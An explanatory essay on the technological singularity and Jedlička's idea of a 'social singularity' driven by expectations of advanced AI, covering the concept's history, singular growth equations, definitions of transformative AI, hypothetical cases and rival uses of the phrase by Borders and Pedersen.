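# The Social Singularity and the Technological Singularity

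## What a singularity is, and what counts as transformative AI

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and technological change becomes too fast to foresee or control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society that comes from expecting a technological singularity and is strong enough to redirect AI. The difference matters because the social break could come first and then speed up, alter or prevent the technological one.

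### Where the idea came from

The older idea of a singularity was partly social from the start. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir published the year after the mathematician's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the ways familiar to them. The only record of the conversation is a single sentence in the memoir, which does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase. Just before it, Ulam reported von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose interest in abstract science, so the passage concerns what a civilisation values as well as what it can build.

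The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His date was wrong, and his argument has a gap, because each improvement may be harder to make than the last, which would slow the loop down.

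Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the word in this sense to his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, though Vinge later recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In the column he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a turning point that nobody can see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He also complained that novelists could no longer extrapolate honestly to a story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war in between kept the world intelligible.

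*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) set out four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Ulam's sentence had put technology and ways of living side by side, whereas Vinge made superhuman intelligence the cause of the upheaval in human life.

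Vinge recognized that the prospect of a singularity would have effects of its own. As it came closer, he wrote, it would "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" until the notion was a commonplace. But he did not think fear would stop it. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else makes the advance first.

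### What careful accounts share

By the 2010s there were so many versions of the singularity that critics doubted whether the term meant anything. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a survey that drew on several years of conferences and an edited volume, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three features.

The first feature is superintelligence, meaning minds so far beyond the best human ones that ordinary measures such as IQ lose their meaning. The second is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. The third is discontinuity, a turning point past which earlier experience is no guide. Eden explained discontinuity with the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that hides whatever lies inside it and lets nothing back out. He thought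 the term "singularity" itself came from black holes and not from mathematics. That fits Vinge's 1983 column well, but it fits Ulam less well, since "essential singularity" is a standard term in the mathematics that he and von Neumann both knew.

Eden's conclusion depends heavily on the word "careful", and people who agree on the three features can still disagree about much else. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics in the edited volume, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but saw no discontinuity, only one more step in a very long rise of complexity. Eden also found that "singularity" refers to two different scenarios. In the first, machines become superintelligent. In the second, people become superintelligent by merging with their technology. Most writers treat the first as a danger and the second as a triumph.

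Popular usage is looser still. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists four senses of the word. The first, used at Singularity University, a teaching organisation, means little more than the rapid disruption of an industry, as when digital photography displaced film. Transpolitica's own definition adds to Eden's features the requirement that the change last a decade at most once it starts.

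### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

"Acceleration" can refer to two different kinds of curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity x rises by a fixed percentage each year, so that dx/dt = a·x, where t is time and a is the growth rate. The curve gets very steep, but x is finite on every date.

A true singularity requires the percentage itself to rise as x rises. The simplest equation with that property is

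dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), with e greater than 0.

Growth per unit of x is now a·x^e, which increases with x. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating from a starting value x0 gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − a·e·t.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, and x therefore becomes infinite, at

t* = 1/(a·e·x0^e).

If a = 0.01 per year, e = 1 and x0 = 1, then t* = 1/(0.01 × 1 × 1) = 100 years, and the solution is x = 1/(1 − t/100). Exponential growth that starts at the same 1% a year is a useful comparison.

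| Year | Exponential (e = 0) | Singular (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.72 | infinite |

The singular curve takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. For the first decade, though, the two columns differ by only about half of one percent, which would be hard to detect in most real data. The singular date is also very sensitive to e. With e = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, it moves from year 100 to year 1,000. Anyone who predicts a singular date from the early part of a curve is therefore relying on an exponent that is hard to estimate from that part.

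Good's loop can be put in these terms by letting x stand for the ability of AI systems. If better systems raise the percentage rate of improvement, e is above zero and progress is faster than exponential. If the growing difficulty of the next gain exactly offsets each gain in ability, e is zero and progress is exponential. If difficulty grows faster than that, e is negative and progress is slower than exponential. AI systems design better AI systems in all three cases, but only the first leads to a singularity at a finite date.

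In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) quoted a well-known numerical version of the first case by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AI systems do the research, their work speeds up along with the hardware. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

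Hutter defined a singularity strictly, as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He distinguished it from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. He expected the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense. If a growth equation reaches infinity at some date, that date is therefore best read as the time by which the equation must have stopped holding. Physical limits are only one possible reason it would stop. Hutter thought the most likely defeater was disinclination, meaning that people might choose not to go ahead, though he did not think even this very likely.

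### The population singularity of 2026

The best-known curve of this kind came from demography. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot began with the standard model of animal populations, such as fruit flies in milk bottles, in which growth per head falls as crowding increases and numbers level off. They suggested that human populations might behave differently because people communicate and form coalitions. A large enough coalition is in effect a single player in a game against nature, so more people could mean better living conditions and faster growth per head.

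To test this they let growth per head rise in proportion to a power of the population N, and fitted the result to 24 published estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. This is the singular equation again, with e = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so it is nearly the worked case above. The typical error across two thousand years of data was around 7 percent. Population became infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, a Friday.

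The stated uncertainty was five and a half years either way, so the day of the week was not meant to be taken seriously. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster's whole paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he never expected the date to hold. The closing pages of von Foerster's paper support this reading. In them, von Foerster and colleagues joked that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death", and then proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold population steady. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to families of just over two children.

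The predicted date has now passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion, while the formula gives more than 200 billion for the start of 2026. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the far end of the error band, the formula still gives over 30 billion people today.

The formula still did well for a long time. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, the halfway point, the world's population was ahead of the formula's prediction. The formula implies growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5% in 1960, 3% by 1994 and about 10% by the start of 2017, but actual growth began to slow in the 1960s. A population that is ahead of a curve can stay ahead for decades after its growth rate starts to fall, so population size was a late sign that growth no longer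 followed the formula.

*1960*, a blog essay about the equation (Alexander, 2019), describes the feedback as a circle in which more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. Falling birth rates cut the second link. Technology kept improving, but it no longer led to more children, and growth per head fell while the population rose. In the notation used above, e went from about 1 to below zero. *The Doomsday That Did Not Come*, a Hebrew article published on the predicted day (Blizovsky, 2026), notes that world fertility is now dropping below the level at which a generation replaces itself. That is slightly lower than the setting the 1960 paper proposed for its peoplo-stat, and it was reached without central control.

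So a social quantity followed a singular curve for many centuries, then left it because people changed how they lived. Families had their own reasons for having fewer children, and the article that made the forecast is unlikely to have caused the worldwide fall in births, so this was probably not a self-defeating forecast, one that fails because people act on it. Alexander also suggests that AI could restore the feedback loop between growth and research. If money can buy artificial researchers, growth in output produces more research without requiring more births.

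### Capability thresholds and transformative AI

Most definitions of advanced AI name a capability threshold, a specified level of what a system can do. Good's ultraintelligent machine is one example. Another is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Researchers can in principle test whether a system has reached such a threshold before it is widely used, so thresholds can also be used to trigger safeguards.

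Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on society. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described it as AI that precipitates a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet this definition while lacking many human abilities, for instance by making surveillance so cheap that it permanently changed the power of states over their citizens.

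Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the size of the change it describes, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that even mass surveillance that let authoritarian governments suppress dissent irreversibly would fall far short of Karnofsky's standard. They thought such surveillance might already be possible, depending more on politics than on technology.

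The social measure has an awkward side, which Karnofsky recognised. A transition on that scale is plain only in retrospect, and "comparable to" leaves much to judgment. He therefore added a second, more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that later gets the main credit for such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
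- It could itself be the technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that did most to drive the transition.

The employment test is effectively a capability threshold. A system could pass it in a laboratory without changing society if employers, regulators or customers kept it out of every workplace. Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implied the other, and he understandably used the detailed one for his forecasts. But this means that even the social concept is defined by capability when someone has to estimate its probability.

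Later users have also changed Karnofsky's definition by adding a requirement of speed. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab for economists, attributes to him a transition comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions "but occurring over a much shorter time period". His short definition has no such clause, so a change spread over a century would count. The added clause gives transformative AI some of the acceleration of a singularity.

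Both kinds of measure are based on AI systems, either on what they can do (capability thresholds) or on what they cause (Karnofsky's definition). But a government might halt a research programme, or investors might put trillions into one, because of what they believe the next generation of systems will be able to do. No capability threshold would then have been crossed, and it is at least doubtful whether AI that does not yet exist could have caused anything.

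## Social singularity as a break caused by expecting advanced AI

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, proposed in August 2026 that beliefs of this kind could produce a singularity of their own. He pointed out that most accounts of the singularity tie a technological breakthrough, such as AGI or an intelligence explosion, to a profound change in society, as Ulam's sentence about von Neumann already did. Jedlička thinks the two can occur separately. People already anticipate a technological singularity and argue about it, so society may change before the technology does.

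He uses "technological singularity" to mean only the appearance of a certain AI technology, which he does not specify. This definition doesn't require runaway acceleration or a point that nobody can see past, so it is much easier to satisfy than Vinge's or Eden's. He also calls the threshold "putative", which allows for a social break caused by expecting a technology that never arrives.

An earlier version of the idea lacks the link to expectation. In *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?*, the abstract of a talk he gave in Prague, Jedlička (2025) wrote that a social singularity becomes more likely once social factors are taken into account, "independent of a purely technological singularity". Read literally, that could include upheavals unrelated to the technology, such as a revolution over bread prices. The 2026 paper narrows the idea to social breaks caused by people's expectation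 of the technology, whether or not the technology arrives.

### Three definitions in one paper

Jedlička defines the social singularity three times within a page or so, and the definitions are not equivalent.

- It is "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". Society acts as though it were already crossing the threshold, or treats the technology's arrival as inevitable.
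- It is the point at which anticipatory responses (things people do because of what they expect AI to become) are powerful enough "to redirect the development, deployment, or governance of AI itself". Here he adds that he means more than backlash, protest or regulatory delay.
- It is "the societal dynamics elicited by its anticipated or actual emergence", where "its" refers to the AI technology.

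A society can have the discontinuity without any redirection. Suppose half of a country's students drop out within a year because they believe superintelligence will make every degree worthless, and savers empty their pension funds for similar reasons. Expectation has abruptly changed life there, but the AI companies, which are all in other countries, carry on as before.

Redirection can also happen without a discontinuity. If a standards body tightened its rules slightly every year out of concern about future systems, it might steer AI onto a different course over several decades without anyone noticing a break in any single year.

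The wording about "societal dynamics" is broad enough to cover both of these examples, as well as a newspaper column about robots or a strike over software that employers installed last year. It doesn't require a break or a redirection, and the word "actual" means that expectation need not be the cause.

From here on, "social singularity" means a break in society that is caused by the expected approach of a technological singularity and is strong enough to change AI's course. This definition excludes reactions to existing AI because people have always expected new technology to change society once it arrives, so including them would lose what is new in Jedlička's proposal. It also excludes panics that don't affect AI, and slow regulation that changes AI's course without a break in society, which he seems to have wanted to exclude.

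The combined definition fits badly with one future that Jedlička describes, in which people ignore the pessimists' warnings, as they ignored Cassandra's prophecies in Greek myth, and the technological singularity follows anyway. He presents this as something that could happen after a social singularity, but warnings that everyone ignored did not redirect anything. The example fits the definition only if the break changed AI without stopping it, for instance by driving the research into military laboratories.

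### Three tests

A rough test of whether expectation caused the break is whether people would have done the same thing if they had all believed that AI would never improve on its present level. If they would, they were reacting to existing AI. The expectation can be false, since Jedlička allows for an "imagined" approach, and it can also be vague. He thinks that dread of hazards nobody can yet name could help to bring on a social singularity. But people must expect something on the scale of a technological singularity. A company that puts off buying AI software because a better version is due in the spring is also acting on an expectation about AI, but one too small to count.

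Most real responses will have mixed causes. In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecast a war later this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike machine minds. He expected the opponents, whom he called Terrans, to strike first because they could not win once artilects existed. Their motive is entirely expectation, but the public in his story starts to panic because of products already in their homes, household robots that get cleverer every year. Asking what would happen if AI never improved is still useful here, because Terrans who believed that robots had reached their limit would have no reason to strike first.

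Jedlička gives no measure of how sudden or how deep the discontinuity must be, and he calls the social singularity a "process" in one sentence and a "point" a few sentences later. He could borrow a standard from political scientists who study institutions. *The Study of Critical Junctures*, by Capoccia and Kelemen, explains that many of them describe history as long periods of stability separated by occasional brief phases of flux, called critical junctures. During these phases, much larger changes are possible and people's choices have lasting effects. Definitions of the term vary, but Capoccia found in *Critical Junctures* that they all focus on developments, generally within a relatively short period, that have a crucial effect on outcomes much later.

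A social singularity has to be both abrupt and radical, but social change can be only one of these. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen studied change that is gradual but radical, and Guardiancich (2011) extended their framework to change that is abrupt but limited, in which the old order survives. A month of riots after which everyone returned to their old routines would be abrupt but not radical. No quantity has to become infinite in a social singularity, so the word "singularity" has a looser meaning here than in a growth equation.

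**Redirection** requires AI to follow a different course from the one it would otherwise have taken, with the change in either direction. The singular growth equation, dx/dt = a·x^(1+e), where x is the ability of AI systems, shows how much the forms of redirection can differ. With a = 0.01, e = 1 and a starting value of 1, x reaches 2 in year 50 and becomes infinite in year 100. Suppose that a social break comes in year 50.

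- A ten-year halt freezes x at 2. Growth then resumes where it left off, and the singular date moves from year 100 to year 110.
- A rush of money doubles a to 0.02. The time remaining is 1/(0.02 × 1 × 2) = 25 years, so the date moves to year 75.
- A lasting ban on using AI to design better AI cuts the feedback loop. If that brings e down to zero or below, there is no singular date at all.

The halt would probably get the most news coverage, but in this model it delays advanced AI by only the ten years it lasts. In practice the delay might be shorter, because computer chips could keep improving while nobody trained new systems on them.

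Jedlička's test is too broad because it counts a change in the governance of AI as redirection. Every new AI law changes that governance, even a law that no developer ever has to obey, so almost any active parliament would meet the test. It seems reasonable to require that a law also affect what developers build or what people can do with it.

### Five invented cases

Suppose someone leaks a forged memo stating that a laboratory has built a superintelligence it cannot control. Within ten days, every major government orders the large data centres to stop training. Nobody has crossed any threshold, and the AI systems in use are the same as before the leak. This is a nearly pure case of a social singularity, provided that the halt has lasting effects. If journalists expose the forgery in week three and training resumes in week four, the change was abrupt but limited. The case passes all three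 tests if governments keep their new controls because they realise how exposed they were.

In the next case, AI systems already on sale put a third of a country's office workers out of a job in two years, and voters elect a party that bans those systems. The break is sharp, and the course of AI has certainly changed. But this is not a social singularity, because people are reacting to what AI has already done to them. It would be one under Jedlička's wording about "anticipated or actual emergence".

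That verdict could reverse if the employers dismissed the workers because of what they expected the next generation of systems to do. Expectation would then have caused the job losses and, through them, the ban. The voters might never know the employers' reason. Jedlička remarks in a footnote that the true cause of layoffs matters less than whom the public holds responsible. That is plausible as a point about politics, but it makes the expectation test harder to apply, because an observer would have to know why the employers acted as well as why the voters did.

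An investment boom that doubles the speed of AI progress is the hardest of the five cases. Investors are paying for systems that do not exist yet, so expectation is plainly at work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of essays by people at the forefront of AGI development, draws on a branch of sociology that studies how promising a technology attracts the money, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. The boom is therefore a self-fulfilling forecast. It also counts as redirecting AI, because Jedlička's account explicitly includes acceleration, though most of his examples involve conflict and resistance.

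The AI boom may not have caused a break in society. Expectation and faster progress are not enough, because investors routinely fund technologies before they exist, and by that standard AI's social singularity would have begun with the first research grant. A boom counts as a social singularity only if society reorganises itself around it, not if it mainly affects share prices. For example, a government might, within two years, direct a third of the country's electricity and most of its engineering graduates into AI and suspend the laws that stand in the way.

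In the next example, governments negotiate for twenty years over the risks of future superintelligence, then sign a treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use for training. The expectation of superintelligence caused the treaty, and the treaty redirects AI. But the change came too slowly to be a social singularity. The treaty may alter the future more than the forged memo did, but the tests for a social singularity do not measure importance.

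*Radical change as gradual transformation*, a work on how technology and society change together, argues that the changes new technologies trigger do not come as radical fractures over short periods. A historian looking back might still see a break here, but on this account, what looks like radical change after ten, twenty or thirty years is the result of long processes of search and restructuring. If this is right, sharp breaks of the kind Jedlička has in mind should be rare. He could reply that his break comes from a belief about a technology, which can spread much faster than the technology itself.

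Slow talks can also end suddenly. If nineteen years of deadlock gave way to two weeks of panic in which every delegation signed, that would count as a break. Jedlička finds it quite imaginable that the social pressures he describes would build for years or decades before erupting, seemingly without warning.

In the last case, a laboratory builds a superintelligence and nobody outside notices. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a new capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three dates that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, when widely used products include it, and when it measurably affects areas such as productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs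 until 2045 could therefore both be right, although a sufficiently capable system might shorten the gap by helping to deploy itself.

There is no social singularity, because nobody outside the laboratory expects anything new. There has been a technological singularity by Jedlička's definition, because the technology has appeared, but not yet by the fuller definition, which also requires change too fast to foresee or control.

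### Which comes first

Either singularity could happen without the other, and if both happen, either could come first. Counting the possibility that neither happens, there are five cases.

| Order | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Neither | AI levels off or spreads slowly, and laws and habits adjust as they did to earlier technologies. |
| Social only | Fear of superintelligence brings a sudden and lasting halt, and nobody ever builds one. |
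| Technological only | A developer builds superintelligence while most people are indifferent or unaware, and expectation never causes a break. |
| Social first | A panic or a crash programme changes the course of AI, and superintelligence arrives later by the new route. |
| Technological first | Superintelligence already exists in secret when society breaks over the prospect that someone will build it. |

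"Social only" is the outcome de Garis's Terrans hope to bring about. He expected the Cosmists, who want to build artilects, to foresee the Terrans' attack and prepare for it, and he predicted that the war would kill billions. When he asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually divided between 50/50 and 60/40, and he took the nearly even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be. However, people who attend such lectures are not a representative sample of humanity, and their opinions on building artilects are weak evidence of who would fight.

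"Social only" could be very hard to tell from "neither", because if a halt lasts, nobody finds out whether superintelligence would have arrived without it. Supporters will believe the halt saved the world, and sceptics will believe it stopped something that was never going to happen. Jedlička observes that the idea of a technological singularity can be self-defeating, and any self-defeating forecast raises this doubt.

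The "technological only" row covers cases where superintelligence could transform society, as long as the expectation of it had not done so first. Society might also change much less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on AI progress beyond the human level, leaves open whether AGI will radically change the economy, politics and culture or will prove to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt. The "normal technology" outcome belongs in this row only if reaching AGI is enough to count as a technological singularity. If the threshold is runaway change, that outcome belongs under "neither".

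"Technological first" is possible, even though people cannot normally expect something that has already happened. They may not know that it has happened, as in the table, or they may be expecting a further threshold. For example, a country that adapted to AGI without a break might still break at the prospect of superintelligence. Most readers would probably picture a superintelligence appearing in public and throwing society into turmoil, which does not count as a social singularity because it is a reaction to actual AI.

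The order also depends on whether the technological singularity has already begun. On 28 November, Bauschard (2026) suggested in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that it may have. He pointed to a week in which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. That week, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also posted proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, five hours apart. Less than six weeks earlier, the economist John Quiggin (2026) had written in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a post that drew on his 2005 review, that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

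Quiggin's line has not held up well, at least in mathematics. But proving great theorems is not the same as runaway change, and he was mainly interested in economic growth. If AI that can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians is enough for a technological singularity, then "social first" is possible only if the social break has already happened. If a technological singularity requires runaway change, all five rows are still open.

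### What Jedlička leaves open

Jedlička does not claim to know when a social singularity would come or what form it would take. Revolutions, coups and wars have often surprised experts, the public and even the people taking part, and he sees no reason why this upheaval would be easier to foresee. In a footnote, he allows that a sufficiently advanced AI with enough data might be able to predict such events or set them off.

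The outcome is as uncertain as the timing. He writes that authorities who suppress a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. A successful revolt might target AI companies and researchers, while a counter-revolution might target the people trying to restrain them. He expects results to differ between countries because their institutions differ.

He does not settle how much of the world has to break. If one country halts AI and the rest continue, AI has changed course in that country, but Vinge's objection that somebody else will make the advance still applies. A break in a country that makes most of the world's advanced chips could redirect AI everywhere, while an equally violent break in a country that only buys AI services might barely affect AI development.

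Jedlička also concedes that he has no systematic procedure for turning the social mechanisms he lists into scenarios, and he has not specified the conditions under which any one of them would decide the outcome. He leaves both tasks to later research and presents his framework as a way to widen the range of scenarios people consider, not as a complete predictive model. Nobody can yet use it to estimate the probability of a social singularity by a given year. The three tests can help classify an event after it has happened, but only once its effects have lasted, so an observer in week two of the forged memo case could not tell a social singularity from a scare.

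## Other uses of the phrase and rival social accounts of the singularity

Jedlička was not the first to write of a "social singularity". The American futurist Max Borders published a book under that title in 2018, and at least two other works used the phrase before August 2026, each with a different meaning. Several other writers write only of a "singularity" but argue that the event is social. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. For example, the success of a company that dismissed all its managers would support Borders's argument but have no bearing on Jedlička's.

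### Borders and the end of hierarchy

Borders defines the social singularity as the point at which networks replace hierarchies as the way large societies organise themselves. On Free Thoughts, a libertarian podcast, he called it "the inflection point between hierarchy and network". After that point, people would no longer need governments or firms with a monopoly on decisions, and they could switch between systems of rules far more easily than now.

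He welcomes the prospect. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 76*, he describes it as running parallel to the technological singularity, with people getting better at working together while computers get more powerful. His argument does not depend on anyone building a superintelligence, although he claims in the book's subtitle that decentralisation will help people "avoid the robot apocalypse".

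Borders's argument starts from a limit on how much information one person can handle. A ruler who cannot keep up delegates to governors, who delegate to lieutenants, but each of them has a limit too. Borders borrows the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam's idea that once a society gets complicated enough, its hierarchies have to change or collapse.

They can survive for a long time first, which Borders explains with an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A mohair subsidy is worth a lot to the few people who produce mohair and costs each taxpayer almost nothing, so the producers lobby for it and the taxpayers never notice. Borders thinks networks can reverse this pattern, and his example is Uber. Many cities protected taxi owners by limiting the number of licences. Once crowds of people were using the app, the benefits were spread across all of them, while city governments bore the cost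 of enforcing the old rules.

Borders calls an invention of this kind a "subversive innovation", meaning one that could replace intermediaries such as banks, managers and national governments. He applies the idea most boldly to the state. Under what he calls polyarchy, somebody in Texas could join Singapore's system of medical savings accounts without moving. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would let strangers fund shared projects without going through an official. *Should we look forward to the Social Singularity?* (2018), a friendly review of the book, concedes that it does not yet seem possible to give a concrete example of how this would work for public goods. It also remarks that Borders mixes what he expects with what he wants, as he admits.

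A serious objection is that networks concentrate power too. The best evidence probably comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchain software and let token holders vote or delegate their votes. They are close to what Borders had in mind. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 DAOs, 52 of which had data on delegates. In the median case, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. In about two-thirds of the DAOs whose delegates together had enough votes for a quorum, one delegate could meet it alone.

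According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026), the designers of DAOs introduced token registration, staking (locking tokens up for a period) and delegation to improve security or get more people to take part, but all three also help to concentrate voting power. If that is right, rich founders are only part of the explanation for that concentration.

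Rutt, who hosts the show, raised related doubts. He said that network effects let a few companies grow enormous, and that currencies that supposedly require no trust still depend on a small group of developers. The same complaint applies to Uber, Borders's best example. Uber freed riders from the licensing system, but it is a company with bosses, and it sets the terms for its drivers.

Borders can answer this, because he objects only to formal hierarchies. A basketball team passes to Michael Jordan because he scores, whether or not anyone orders it to, and Borders thinks such "hierarchies of competence" are healthy. A delegate with 42% of the votes could be an example, and Madhwal and colleagues say their figures do not show collusion or capture. But this answer works only if members can leave and have somewhere worth going, and leaving a network gets harder as more people join it. Some firms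 operate without managers, such as the Californian tomato processor Morning Star, which Borders knows well, but there is much less evidence for the forecast that whole societies will follow.

By 2020 he was less sure of the timing. Experts had told him that his plan for a blockchain mutual-aid fund would get him in trouble with about six American regulators unless he moved abroad, and he told Rutt that he had underestimated the state. On Free Thoughts he said he feared the United States would collapse before anything like his singularity arrived.

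Expecting advanced AI plays no part in any of this. Borders told Rutt that part of a futurist's job is to make optimistic, self-fulfilling prophecies, but the one he hopes people will act on is about decentralisation.

### Pedersen's five curves

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post of February 2026, comes much closer to Jedlička and got there six months earlier. Pedersen wanted a date for the singularity, so he collected five measures of AI progress:

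- scores on MMLU, a standard exam for language models
- the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour posted over the previous twelve months on arXiv, a website where researchers share new work
- the share of code written by AI, taken from figures for the coding assistant Copilot

To each he fitted a hyperbola,

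x(t) = k/(ts − t) + c,

which becomes infinite at the date ts. The constants k and c stretch the curve and shift it up or down. With k = 100, ts = 100 and c = 0, this is the singular growth curve that starts at 1% a year and blows up in year 100.

He first tried to find the single date that best fit all five series, but this failed because the best date was always at the far end of whatever range he searched. A hyperbola that reaches infinity centuries away is almost straight over the few years covered by the data, and a straight line fits noisy data well.

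He therefore tested each series separately. For every candidate date, he found the best k and c and calculated R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve explains. He reasoned that if a series bends towards a finite date, R² should peak near that date and then fall, but if the series is close to a line, R² should keep rising slowly as the candidate date moves later. R² peaked only for the count of papers on emergence, on a Tuesday in 2034. When he dropped that series, the date estimated from the rest moved back to the edge of the search range, while dropping any of the others changed nothing.

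Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a steady rate while human attention to them was accelerating without limit. He called the result "The Social Singularity", the point at which people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines. He thought it was already under way. His evidence included layoffs made in expectation of AI and the concentration of the S&P 500, where ten companies, nearly all linked to AI, made up 40.7% of the index in 2025.

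He acknowledges several of the faults in his method. The whole result depends on one series. The Copilot series has only two data points, and a curve with two adjustable constants passes exactly through any two points, whatever the date. MMLU scores are close to their maximum. After a reader found errors in three of those scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, which shows that the machine data had little effect on the result.

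The comparison between people and machines is more lopsided than he admits, though. Two of the four machine measures, MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code, are percentages, so they could not have grown toward infinity and passed his test. He flattened a third, tokens per dollar, by taking its logarithm before fitting it. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth, so the steady improvement he describes in that series was a constant percentage rise.

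The one series that did pass may not be hyperbolic either, because a peak in R² shows only that a curve bends upwards, and other curves do too. The ratio of a curve's second derivative to its first measures how sharply it bends. This ratio is always b for exponential growth at rate b, and 2/(ts − t) for a hyperbola. The hyperbola that best matches an exponential will therefore reach its singularity roughly 2/b years after the middle of the data. If the number of papers grew by a constant 20% a year, b would be about 0.18, and Pedersen's test would indicate a singularity about eleven years after the midpoint. The first half of an S-shaped curve, which later levels off, would produce the same false result.

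He ruled out exponentials at the start because they never reach infinity on a finite date, instead of comparing one with the hyperbola. This assumed that there is such a date, which he needed to show.

The count may not measure attention very well either. A growing field publishes more papers on almost everything, so the share of AI papers that discuss emergence would have been a better figure. The count also covers only researchers, who may write about surprising behaviour because the machines have started to surprise them. Pedersen says the crux is whether this excitement leads or lags behind real progress, but he doesn't resolve the question.

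So the 2034 date deserves no weight. His social claim has to be judged separately, on the evidence of layoffs and share prices, which do not depend on his curve.

### Breaks that existing AI causes

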